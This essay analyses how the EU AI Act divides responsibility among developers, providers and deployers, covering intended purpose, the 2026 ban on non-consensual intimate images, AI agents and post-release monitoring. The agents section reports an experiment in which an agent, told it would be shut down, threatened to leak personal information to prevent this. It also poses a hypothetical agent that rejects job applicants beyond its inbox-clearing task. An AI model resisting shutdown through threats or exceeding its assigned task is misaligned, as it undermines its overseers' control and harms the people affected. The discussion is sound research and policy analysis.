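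Brown finds that AI supply chains have much in common with others in the technology industry. They need a lot of capital and scarce inputs, and they rely on components made by others. One widely used AI framework, Caffe, depended on more than 130 software libraries. Technology companies outside AI also lack a clear view of their suppliers. Brazilian police found in 2021 that companies had illegally extracted gold from Kayapó indigenous land, and some of it may have ended up in phones and game consoles, although large technology firms had codes of conduct for suppliers.

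Brown does see differences. AI models are newer and more complex, change faster, and have a wider range of uses. This makes it hard to specify exactly what a model should do, and therefore to say who is at fault when something goes wrong.

So the product analogy can hold even when a product has suppliers and updates. A carmaker can reasonably answer for its brakes because it orders them for a particular car, tests them and can change supplier if they are bad. B uses A's language model to rank CVs but did not have it built for that purpose. B probably can't look inside the model, and it may have had to accept A's standard contract. The analogy fails where the company with the duties is in this weak position, which will be true of many small firms but not of every company that buys in a model.

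Better contracts would help only up to a point. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the company that uses a system. Suppliers may keep it confidential, they may not know they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' technologies interact. A contract can require A to disclose a risk it knows about, but not one it has not noticed, so someone still has to test the finished tool in the setting where C will use it.

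### The draft's own rules on change

The draft included rules for high-risk systems after their sale, so it did not treat them as finished products. The European Commission's *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021) defined a "substantial modification" as a later change that affects whether the system meets the requirements or that alters its intended purpose. Such a change would have required a new conformity assessment. Providers would also have had to monitor their systems after sale.

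Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius list further duties of this kind. Providers had to keep their risk management up to date throughout the system's lifetime and document planned changes, actual changes and the role of any pre-trained models. The University of Aberdeen noted in a response that the draft "promises to regulate the entire lifecycle of AI", although the rules the response mentions concern innovation and development, which come before sale.

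Edwards acknowledged that the draft took some account of later changes, but thought it did not go nearly far enough. Her view has some support in the draft, which let the provider itself set out, in its conformity assessment, which later changes would count as substantial. Engler and Renda point out that this gave the vendor of a learning system some freedom to limit its own legal exposure. Edwards adds that the companies using the system were supposed to report faults but had little incentive to do so.

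A more serious weakness was that these rules applied only to high-risk systems. In Edwards's chain, the academic, the start-up and the cloud company supplied nothing high-risk, so none of them had to monitor what happened next. The draft dealt much better with changes to one company's product than with risks that appeared as a system passed from one company to another.

Few dispute that AI systems change after release. *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, another Brussels think tank, describes modern systems as "rarely static", and how to divide responsibility along the value chain is still one of its questions.

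### The case for one answerable company

There is a good argument for making one company answerable, even if it does not know everything, because an inspector who finds a fault then knows whom to call. If four companies share a duty, each may wait for the others to act and blame them afterwards, like the software firm and the public authority in the trustworthiness example. A single provider also has a reason to choose its suppliers carefully, because it will have to pay any fine.

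To make this choice, Engler and Renda use the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea that the law should put responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can most effectively identify and reduce a risk. They ask where in the chain the risk is easiest to detect and who is best placed to act on it. These questions may have different answers. For example, C may be the first to notice that the CV-ranking tool rejects most parents returning to work, while only A or B can correct the cause. The answers may also vary between the seven arrangements, so a rule that always makes the same company responsible will sometimes put responsibility on the wrong one.

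Edwards wanted providers and deployers of general-purpose systems to share responsibility, which would suit cases where one company notices the problem and another has to fix it. She admitted that deciding who does what would be difficult and left most of it open, and Cobbe and colleagues deliberately offered no concrete proposals. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests looking at each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without reducing the responsibility of the company that uses the system. These factors can conflict, as when A has the most control over its model but knows nothing about the applicant, D.

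Sharing duties widely also has a drawback. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that companies outside the high-risk areas may have to help their customers comply with high-risk rules, and calls for clear limits on such obligations. A firm that sells a spelling checker, for example, could have to answer questions from every employer that adds it to a recruitment system.

However, the law can name one company for an authority to approach first and still require that company's suppliers to provide information or correct faults. If B has to answer to the authority about the CV-ranking tool, that does not justify A withholding information about the model from B.

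### Two complaints with different targets

Edwards made two criticisms that are easy to confuse. The first was that the draft placed too few obligations on downstream companies, which adapt and use AI systems. The second was that legislators were letting upstream suppliers of general-purpose systems avoid responsibility, and only this one is about developers escaping accountability.

The argument about finished products mainly supports the complaint about downstream companies. If C's use of the tool matters as much as B's design, C ought to have more duties, but it doesn't follow that A or B has too few. A developer could even use the same argument to defend itself, saying that it cannot be responsible for safety if so much depends on what others do later. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Three proposals to strengthen the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), which Edwards helped to develop,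 warned that providers may claim they cannot foresee how others will use their systems, while the companies that can see the effects may lack the legal rights or practical means to fix the problems.

The complaint about upstream suppliers also depends on a premise about power. Edwards argued that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon control the infrastructure, training data and models, and have the resources to test and change them. She therefore criticised the Council's draft Article 52a for relieving these companies of the high-risk duties. Engler and Renda thought the article only clarified the Commission's text, under which a model without an intended purpose already could not be high-risk. Edwards had also noted that large language models might largely fall outside the original rules. If so, removing the Council's article would not have closed the gap, because the gap was already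 there in the Commission's text.

The two complaints also need different remedies. The final Act largely addresses the complaint about downstream companies. From December 2027, C will have to arrange human oversight, monitor the tool and tell D that it is using the tool. These duties don't require A to do anything, even if C's monitoring reveals a bias that comes from A's training data.

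## Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

A developer can defend itself by saying that it built a system for one purpose and someone else used it for another. Under the Act, the strength of this defence depends on two definitions in Article 3.

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies for it, including the context and conditions of use. The provider specifies this in its instructions, advertising and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. If a provider advertises in a brochure that its CV-ranking tool can also pick staff for promotion, then that use is part of the tool's intended purpose, even if the provider's engineers never had it in mind.

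Under Article 3(13), reasonably foreseeable misuse is a use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The user need not intend any harm. Suppose B sells its tool to help recruiters decide which CVs to read first. A recruiter at employer C who is short of time may reject everyone below the top twenty without reading their CVs. B didn't intend this use, but it is a predictable result of time pressure.

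### What the two definitions decide

For the uses on the Act's list, the intended purpose decides whether a system is high-risk. The provider has to settle the classification before release. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, and that human involvement does not change the classification. B's tool would therefore be high-risk from its first day on sale, even if recruiters made every final decision.

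Foreseeable misuse matters at a later stage. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must evaluate the risks that may arise from both its intended use and its foreseeable misuse. B would have to consider the hurried recruiter and warn C of the danger in its instructions. B might also have to change the tool, for example by hiding the ranking until someone has opened each CV. But according to recital 65, in the Act's explanatory preamble, addressing foreseeable misuse should not require the provider to train the system further, although the legislators encourage such training.

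Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, so if a system's intended purpose keeps it out of that category, the provider has no duty under Article 9 to consider misuse. Predictable misuse alone does not make the system high-risk either. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) notes that, in the Commission's view, reasonably foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose.

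The rules for AI in regulated products depend less on the provider's intentions. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, a component counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people, whatever the provider meant it to do. Software that a lift manufacturer describes as an energy saver would still be a safety component if its failure could open the doors between floors. The Act has no similar test for recruitment software.

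### Can a provider describe its way out?

One objection is that providers write the documents that define the intended purpose, so they can limit their own duties through their wording. Edwards raised this about upstream developers in 2022, and the final Act did not clearly resolve it. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, it remained unsettled whether a provider could avoid high-risk status by describing a purpose outside the high-risk list, or whether authorities could consider the system's actual use.

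The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. This applies especially where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. Limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

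Suppose firm A sells a general chatbot whose terms forbid hiring decisions. C pastes in 200 CVs and asks for the ten best candidates. Whether A has supplied a high-risk system depends on what else A has told its customers:

1. A's website features a retailer that used the chatbot to draw up shortlists in half the time. The chatbot is high-risk, because A promotes the very use that its terms forbid.
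2. A advertises the chatbot as an assistant for any office task and never mentions hiring outside the terms. The chatbot is probably high-risk, since one clause in the terms is hardly a consistent exclusion and anyone can foresee that employers will paste in CVs.
3. A states the exclusion clearly in its terms, instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The chatbot is probably not high-risk when A supplies it. C has gone outside its purpose and may itself become the provider of a high-risk system.

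Many companies would have to change their marketing to move from the second case to the third. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that providers of general-purpose AI often advertise it for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. In its view, the draft in effect presumes that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, which "may set a high bar" for providers that want to show otherwise.

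That addresses providers that hide an exclusion in the small print, but it does much less about providers that word their documents carefully. The Commission's test concerns how A describes the chatbot, so A can pass it without making the chatbot refuse to rank CVs. Between the second and third cases, A might change only its website and manuals. C would get the same ten names from the same software, and applicant D would face the same risk of an unfair rejection. But the duty to test for bias would have moved from A, which trained the model, towards C, which cannot inspect it.

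Article 9's rule on misuse therefore also would not cover hiring with A's chatbot. In the first two cases, hiring is part of the intended purpose, so it is not misuse. In the third, it is misuse, but the chatbot is not high-risk, so Article 9 does not apply to A.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers will make the first assessment, under the supervision of national authorities. The high-risk rules do not apply to recruitment until December 2027, so no authority has yet had to decide a case like A's.

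### Why not make the supplier assess every use?

A could reply that it cannot test a chatbot for everything people might do with it. To test it for hiring, A would need CVs from many trades and countries, and some idea of what a good shortlist looks like in each. The same chatbot could also mark exams or help an official assess asylum claims, and A would need different data and experts to test each use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* also accepts that developers do not know how others will use their models.

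The Commission's draft allows this reply, because A can exclude uses it does not want to assess. That seems fair for uses A has never heard of, but less convincing for one it knows to be common. If A runs the chatbot on its own servers and learns that thousands of employers use it to rank applicants, it can hardly claim that C's request was unforeseeable. A could add a warning, block bulk ranking of CVs, or test for the most obvious biases without assessing every possible use.

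There is also a practical reason to want some safeguards from the original developer. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that certain protections, such as stopping a model from producing prohibited content, work more reliably when they are built into the model than when each company that develops products with it adds its own. In 2026, legislators applied similar reasoning to one kind of content.

### The ban on intimate images made without consent

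"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude image. Until 2026, EU law dealt with such images mainly through rules on privacy and transparency. Then people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make millions of non-consensual sexual images of women and children, according to Euronews (2026). In January 2026, 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, called for nudification apps to be banned under the AI Act (MLex, *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act*, 2026).

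The EU could already act against X under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, and the Commission opened an investigation that month. But Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out that the Act does not cover standalone nudification apps. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that people saw "a lacuna in the law" and that the 2026 amendments were a chance to fill it. Negotiators agreed on the ban in May, and it has applied since 2 December 2026.

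The ban in Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for people who have a legal right to handle it, such as police investigating a crime.

Article 5(1a) then sets different conditions for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system if making such material is the system's intended purpose. A provider also breaks it if both of the following are true:

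- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that result reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. In practice, the rules would work roughly like this:

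| Situation | Provider of the system | Professional user |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells an app for undressing people without their consent | Breaks the ban, because this is the app's purpose | Breaks the ban by using it this way |
| An image generator produces such pictures on request and has no filters | Breaks the ban, even if its terms forbid the pictures | Breaks the ban only by seeking such pictures; a shop may use it for furniture adverts |
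| A user finds a new way around strong, up-to-date filters | Probably complies, if it takes reasonable steps to correct the fault | Breaks the ban |
| Someone retrains a generator on explicit pictures to remove its limits | Original provider probably complies, if this took significant technical modification | Breaks the ban by using the altered system to make such pictures |
| An innocent request produces a nude picture by accident | Depends on whether others can reproduce the result and on the safeguards | Complies |

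### How the ban links misuse to design

The ban in the second row of the table differs from the high-risk rules because a provider of an image generator cannot avoid it by declaring that it never intended anyone to make such pictures. An authority can look beyond the provider's description and examine how the provider trained the system, what the system can do and which safeguards it has. If a predictable request produces a prohibited picture every time, the user has misused the system, but the provider is also responsible for making the misuse so easy.

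The 2026 amendments give examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs, detecting abuse, acting on complaints and restricting usage. A provider that relies only on usage restrictions in its terms of service will struggle to show that it reliably prevents misuse. A company that keeps control of its system, for instance by offering it through a website, may also have to monitor for misuse. The legislators expect corrective measures to take account of how the provider released the system, since software that others have already downloaded is hard to patch.

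It is less certain how effective the safeguards must be. Article 5(1a) requires them to "reliably prevent" the material. Under recital 12 of the amendments, they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A provider whose filter stops 99 requests in 100 could more easily argue that it meets the recital's standard, but with millions of users, the remaining one in 100 could still produce a great many pictures.

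Applied to hiring, the same approach would require A to make its chatbot either refuse to rank CVs or rank them with adequate protection against bias, whatever its terms said. Blocking fake nude pictures of a colleague does little harm, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to make them. But ranking CVs is lawful, and many employers would lose something useful if every general chatbot refused. A duty to build in some protection against misuse that the provider already knows about would be easier to defend than a complete block, but the Act contains no such duty for A's chatbot.

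### What the ban leaves out

For intimate images made without consent, the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. The legislators excluded cartoons, physically impossible bodies and partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so the ban would not normally cover a fake picture of a colleague in swimwear. It also doesn't cover changing the background of an existing nude picture, because this doesn't expose more of the body. These limits do not apply to child sexual abuse material, for which the Act uses the definition in a 2011 EU directive. Companies may still develop systems that can generate explicit images, and adults may use them to make images of themselves or of other adults who have explicitly consented.

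The definition of a deployer also limits this ban, because it excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses AI at home to make a fake nude image from a classmate's photograph is probably not a deployer and so would not break the ban, although doing this may be a crime under national law. This makes the part of the ban that applies to providers more important, since much of the abuse presumably comes from private individuals whom the Act does not regulate.

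The ban applies to AI systems, and the Act does not treat a model alone as a system. The ban may therefore not cover a company that only publishes an open-weight model, which others can download and run themselves, even though it covers anyone who turns that model into an undressing website.

In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) wanted legislators to close several gaps, including the one left by open-weight models. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, including 46 women, who were depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Most were linked to it only indirectly, but eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. "Gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to links to nudification tools, affected 22 members. The ban does not obviously apply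 to a site that only links to such a tool, because the site neither supplies nor uses it. Shultz and colleagues wanted the ban extended to these sites.

On the day the ban began to apply, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. They seemed to rely mainly on checkboxes and pop-up warnings asking users to confirm that they had consent. The researchers tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture to avoid violating a real person's privacy. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free.

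The test suggests that the sites' safeguards are weak, but it does not prove that they broke the law, because the person in the picture did not exist. The legislators expect a system meant for making intimate images to include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent, and a checkbox records only what the uploader claims. At least two sites sent photographs to a model that they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If that label is accurate, the sites are the obvious target for the authorities, and Alibaba's legal position depends on exactly what it supplied.

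National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and violations can draw the Act's highest fines. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* adds that the Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading. It made those requests under the Digital Services Act, which can apply to companies that help people find the apps. Draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

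### Agents that choose their own steps

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, often with little supervision. Its user might ask for a result without describing any steps. This makes it harder to say what the agent's purpose is and who chose that purpose.

*Regulating AI Agents*, which builds partly on a 2025 report by one of its authors and Robin Staes-Polet, concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. The main difficulty is that the provider has to define an agent's purpose before release, but the agent can adapt to tasks that nobody listed. Agents that seriously affect people could therefore fall outside the Act's main duties. The article welcomes the Commission's draft guidelines as "much-needed clarity" because, under them, an agent sold for general use would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently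 excluded high-risk uses.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* starts instead from the user, who alone sets the goal, while the agent has "solution autonomy", the freedom to choose how to reach it. The paper would still hold the firm that uses an agent primarily responsible, with suppliers sharing responsibility for the risks they help to create. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research, though the authors take responsibility for the views. Three of the four regimes the paper examines are rules for online platforms, data protection and UK financial services, where the user is often a regulated company with its own compliance staff and so in a stronger position than a small employer.

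The two analyses agree that model developers cannot foresee every use, but *Regulating AI Agents* puts more weight on what providers of systems and models can do. It also doubts that requiring providers to disclose information is enough when responsibility is so fragmented. The analyses disagree partly because they are discussing different laws. Under the AI Act, the provider's materials define the intended purpose, regardless of the goal a user later sets.

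Suppose C asks an office agent to fill a warehouse job. The agent collects applications, ranks the CVs and sends rejections. C never told it to rank anyone, but ranking is an ordinary step in the recruitment C asked for, so C can't reasonably claim surprise. If the agent's provider advertised it for any office task, the Commission's draft would probably make the provider responsible for a high-risk system as well.

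Now suppose C only asks the agent to clear a crowded inbox, and the provider has excluded hiring in all its materials. The agent finds forty job applications, judges most of them weak and rejects them. The provider did not intend a hiring decision, and C did not ask for one. It is unclear whether C has changed the agent's purpose, and therefore whether anyone has the duties of a high-risk provider. Neither analysis resolves a case like this. The provider could still have foreseen that an inbox might contain job applications, even if it could not have predicted what this agent would do with them.

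Foreseeable misuse doesn't fit such cases well either, because it mainly concerns how people, or other systems, use an AI system. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which an agent in a simulated company was given the goal of promoting US industrial competitiveness. The agent learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. It was pursuing its goal by means no reasonable user would have wanted, but nobody had misused it.

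If such an agent were high-risk, its provider would have to treat this as a risk of intended use under Article 9, at least now that experiments have shown it can happen. Stranger behaviour may be harder to foresee, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that holding people responsible for what they can foresee and control "may become increasingly unworkable". *Regulating AI Agents* also finds that the Act's performance measures suit agents badly. An agent that allocates scarce housing support has to balance efficiency against fairness and local priorities, so there may be no single correct answer to measure its accuracy against.

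The ban on intimate images deals more directly with steps an agent takes that nobody requested. If an agent making a publicity video generates a fake nude of a real actor, a deployer that did not seek the image does not break the ban, but the provider does if the result was foreseeable and reproducible and the agent lacked adequate safeguards. An authority would not have to decide who chose to generate the image. No such rule exists for the agent that rejects job applicants while clearing an inbox.

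## Changes to a system after its release

A provider settles a system's intended purpose before release, but the software may keep changing for years. Edwards objected in 2022 that the draft gave too little weight to what happens after sale. Under the final Act, the provider of a high-risk system must keep monitoring it and reassess it after certain changes. These rules work best when the provider makes the change and knows about it, and less well when a supplier makes it. The rules may not cover many systems already on sale.

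Unless stated otherwise, the examples below assume that firm B first sells its CV-ranking tool after the high-risk rules start to apply to it in December 2027.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Under Article 3(23), a change to an AI system after its release is a "substantial modification" if both of these conditions are true:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment.
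- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, even if the provider sells no more copies and only the current customer keeps using it.

The draft's definition did not include the first condition, so the draft exempted planned changes only in systems that continue to learn after release. The final Act keeps this exemption for changes to a learning system "and its performance" that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Its new definition also excludes planned changes to any other system.

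Exempting planned changes makes sense because providers would retrain less often if every round required a new assessment, and a hiring tool that was never updated for new job titles would get worse. Planning also makes the provider think early about how its system might drift. The weakness is that the provider writes the plan and, in most of the listed areas, nobody else has to approve it.

The provider is also the first to judge whether an unplanned change "affects" compliance, and the Act does not define "affects". Read literally, the word covers even a repair that removes a bias, and requiring a full reassessment for each repair would discourage providers from making them.

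If B decides that a change is substantial, B carries out the new assessment itself, because recruitment software does not need outside certification. When a notified body certifies a system, the certificate lasts at most four years for listed uses and five for AI in regulated products, so someone outside the company eventually reviews the system again. B's own assessment has no expiry date. B must keep its declaration of conformity up to date, but if it never considers a change substantial, it could rely on its first assessment for as long as it sells the tool.

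The Commission could settle some of these questions in its planned guidelines on substantial modification, which it lists in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but no draft seems to be out yet. The May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems cover only classification, and guidance on compliance duties is due to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

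### Three changes to the hiring tool

Suppose that every three months B uses recent applications to retrain the part of the tool that ranks CVs. In its initial assessment, B describes where the data will come from, which tests each new version must pass and how far scores for men and women may differ. Retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. If B releases a version whose results fall outside them, it has made an unplanned change and probably needs a new assessment. A plan that only promises to "improve the tool with new data" would protect B much less, because it does not describe any particular change in performance. The Act does not specify how precise the plan must be.

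Suppose B adds a forecast of how long each applicant will stay in the job, which its assessment did not cover. The forecast needs its own data and accuracy tests, and it might mark down women in their thirties because some of them will take parental leave. It therefore affects compliance, so B must assess the tool again, even though the tool is still for recruitment. If B started selling the tool for choosing whom to promote, the change of purpose alone would require a new assessment. A new button for printing the shortlist would not require one, even if the original assessment did not cover it, because the button would affect neither compliance nor purpose.

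The third change comes from firm A. B's tool sends each CV to A's language model, which runs on A's servers. A replaces the model with a newer version without telling B. B has not changed its own code, but the tool now ranks the same CVs in a different order. The definition covers "a change to an AI system" and does not require that the provider make the change. A's update can therefore be a substantial modification of B's tool, and B may need a new assessment for a change it did not make and may not have noticed. Whether A would become the tool's provider depends on the separate rules for modification by another firm.

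B can partly protect itself. It could plan for new versions of the model in its initial assessment and set the tests they must pass. It could also run the same few hundred sample CVs through the tool every day and check whether the results change. The written agreement that the Act requires between A and B could oblige A to announce updates and keep the old version running while B tests the new one.

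However, in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a CERRE paper, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) expect smaller providers to struggle to get all their suppliers to agree to this. They also describe products that choose between several models depending on the user's question. Different suppliers may then contribute to two answers given a minute apart, which makes it hard to decide what counts as a change.

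### Duties that continue after sale

Article 72 requires B to monitor its tool throughout the tool's lifetime, in proportion to the technology and the risks. B must collect and analyse data on the tool's performance to check whether the tool still complies and whether anything needs correcting. Where relevant, it must also examine how the tool interacts with other AI systems. B sets out how it will do this in a plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. Under the plan, employers might report every quarter how many men and women applied and how many of each were shortlisted.

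Employer C must monitor the tool by following B's instructions and, "where relevant", pass information back to B. Meyers and colleagues point out that the Act does not define when information is relevant or how much C must share. B can fill this gap by listing in the instructions what it wants to know. If B lists only crashes and error messages, it may never learn that the shortlists have changed. A public body that had to assess the impact on fundamental rights before using a system must update that assessment when the circumstances change.

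When something goes wrong, logs can help to find the cause. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise the driver's colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. Without logs, neither the driver nor a safety representative can establish whether the fault lay in the sensors or the training data.

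In the hiring example, B and C each keep logs, but Meyers and colleagues note that the Act does not specify who else can see them, or when one company must hand them to another. The six-month minimum may also be too short, because a pattern of discrimination can take longer to become visible.

These rules would not apply directly to the forklift, because the European Union's 2026 amendments removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission must write corresponding requirements, including monitoring and incident reporting, into machinery law, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

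Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. An incident counts even if the system caused the harm only indirectly. The provider must report as soon as it finds that the system probably played a part, and no later than these deadlines, which run from when the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the incident:

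| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement (roughly, one that harms people in several member states) | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the system. Before telling the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, so B could not retrain its tool and then report that it had found no bias.

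If a deployer discovers a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes on the reporting duties in Article 73 itself.

Discrimination is often harder to recognise as an incident than an injury is. B may see only that the tool shortlists fewer women than men, and it would have to judge whether this breaks EU equality law. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, point out that this type of product law previously protected only health and safety. They ask what part market surveillance authorities will play in identifying breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission was due to issue guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025, but by November it had published only a draft.

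Authorities can also act without a report. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, they can inspect a high-risk system's training data and, if other evidence is insufficient, its source code. Under Article 82, they can order measures against a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk, even if it passed its assessment before sale.

Outside the high-risk category, providers do not have to run a monitoring system. They must still inform the authorities if they have reason to believe that their AI system presents a risk, but they are less likely to discover a risk without monitoring.

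### One fault, from the employer's office to the developer

Suppose A's new model gives lower scores to CVs that mention part-time work. Parents returning to work start to disappear from C's shortlists. A can correct the fault at its source, but news of it has to travel a long way to reach A:

| Who needs to know | What the Act requires | Where the information can stop |
|---|---|---|
| C | C monitors the tool as B's instructions describe | Recruiters look only at the top twenty names, and the instructions do not ask for comparisons |
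| B | C reports risks and serious incidents, and other information "where relevant" | C puts the change down to chance |
| The national authority | B and C report serious incidents | B doubts that anyone has broken equality law |
| A | Neither B nor C has to tell A about a serious incident | B adjusts its own software to compensate and never contacts A |
| Other firms that use A's model | A does not have to warn them | Their tools keep the same fault |

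Meyers and colleagues identified the gaps in the last two rows. If A's model is among the most capable, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, A must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, but it does not have to tell its customers. If the model is not in that class, A has no specific duty to report incidents, even fatal ones. Meyers and colleagues suggest that legislators may have wanted to spare these developers a heavy burden and leave reporting to companies that can better tell whether the model or the system caused the fault. The 2026 changes to Articles 72 and 73 did not close either gap.

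In practice, B has a strong reason to complain to A because B cannot repair the model. A written agreement could also require both firms to report faults to each other. But if B is a small customer, its complaint may go no further than A's help desk.

If a national authority cannot finish investigating B's tool because it lacks information about A's model, it can also ask the AI Office, which must supply within 30 days whatever information it considers relevant. This helps the authority find the cause, but only after somebody has noticed the fault and reported it.

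### Monitoring plans and older systems

The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The 2026 amendments dropped this requirement but kept the duty to monitor. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules apply to recruitment software. The European Union says this will let providers adapt monitoring to their own organisation. That is reasonable, because a company that sells exam-marking software needs different data from one that monitors a water supply. But authorities will find it harder to compare plans that follow no common form.

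The exemption for older systems, in Article 111(2), is more important. Because it covers later units of the same type and model, B could sell its tool to one employer in November 2027 and to hundreds more in 2030 without any conformity assessment, as long as the design did not change significantly. The exemption also applies to "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the Act would not require C to monitor the tool.

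This exemption comes closest to treating AI as a finished product. A "unit" of a "type and model" makes sense for lifts, which a factory can make in identical copies, but B's tool may be a single program on a server that B updates every week. Under recital 39 of the amendments, the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged" and ends with a "significant change", but neither the recital nor the article defines these terms or relates them to substantial modification.

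Two readings are possible. If retraining leaves the design unchanged, the tool could behave very differently by 2030 and still be exempt. If a new language model counts as a new design, many tools built on online models would soon lose their exemption, perhaps overnight because of a supplier's decision. The second reading makes more sense for a tool whose rankings depend on the model. B could reply that its design includes only its own software, and it has good reason to argue this until the Commission or a court decides.

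The exemption may also discourage improvements. If a redesign would reduce bias but trigger all the high-risk duties, B may leave the tool alone. Legislators had a reason to spare existing systems, because making all of them comply on the first day would be expensive and could push harmless tools off the market. But the Act could also have solved that problem by setting a later deadline for private employers' systems, as it already does for systems intended for public authorities.

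### One company before sale, several afterwards

Meyers and colleagues propose treating the periods before and after sale differently. Before sale, they would keep one company, such as the system's provider, primarily responsible for compliance. This avoids several companies carrying out the same checks, and the responsible company has a strong incentive to make its suppliers cooperate.

Meyers and colleagues think fixed roles can do more harm than good after a system is sold. The checks before sale are based on the problems people expected, but the actual harm may be something nobody foresaw. Companies may then spend their time arguing about whose role covers it. Meyers and colleagues would instead make every company in the chain responsible for ensuring that it and the others have the information they need to meet their duties and resolve incidents quickly. An authority or end user could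 approach any of them. The AI Office would give guidance on what to share, and companies would report incidents to a common database, as airlines and cybersecurity firms already do.

In the hiring example, A could no longer keep quiet about a fault on the grounds that B is the provider of the tool. A would have to help B, and probably warn the other firms that use A's model. This would fill the gaps in the last two rows of the table above.

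If every company must make sure that every other company is informed, an authority may struggle to prove which one failed. C does not know who A's other customers are, and A may not know that C exists. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that the Act does not specify what happens when a company withholds information that others need, and they call for clearer enforcement and a way to resolve disputes. Without these, the general duty could lead to the same arguments over blame that they want to avoid.

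The two periods are also hard to separate. B may release a new version every month, and a substantial modification requires B to repeat the assessment it did before sale. The proposal would therefore depend on the current law's uncertain definition of a substantial modification. When A's update changes B's tool, B needs to know whether to prepare a new assessment alone or investigate an incident with A.

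Ståhl and Romani argue that responsibility for new risks at work must stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology rather than pass to workers. The proposal is compatible with this because it concerns companies, not their staff. But an employer could still try to blame a recruiter for missing a pattern that only B or A had the data to see, so shared duties would need to reflect what each party can find out.

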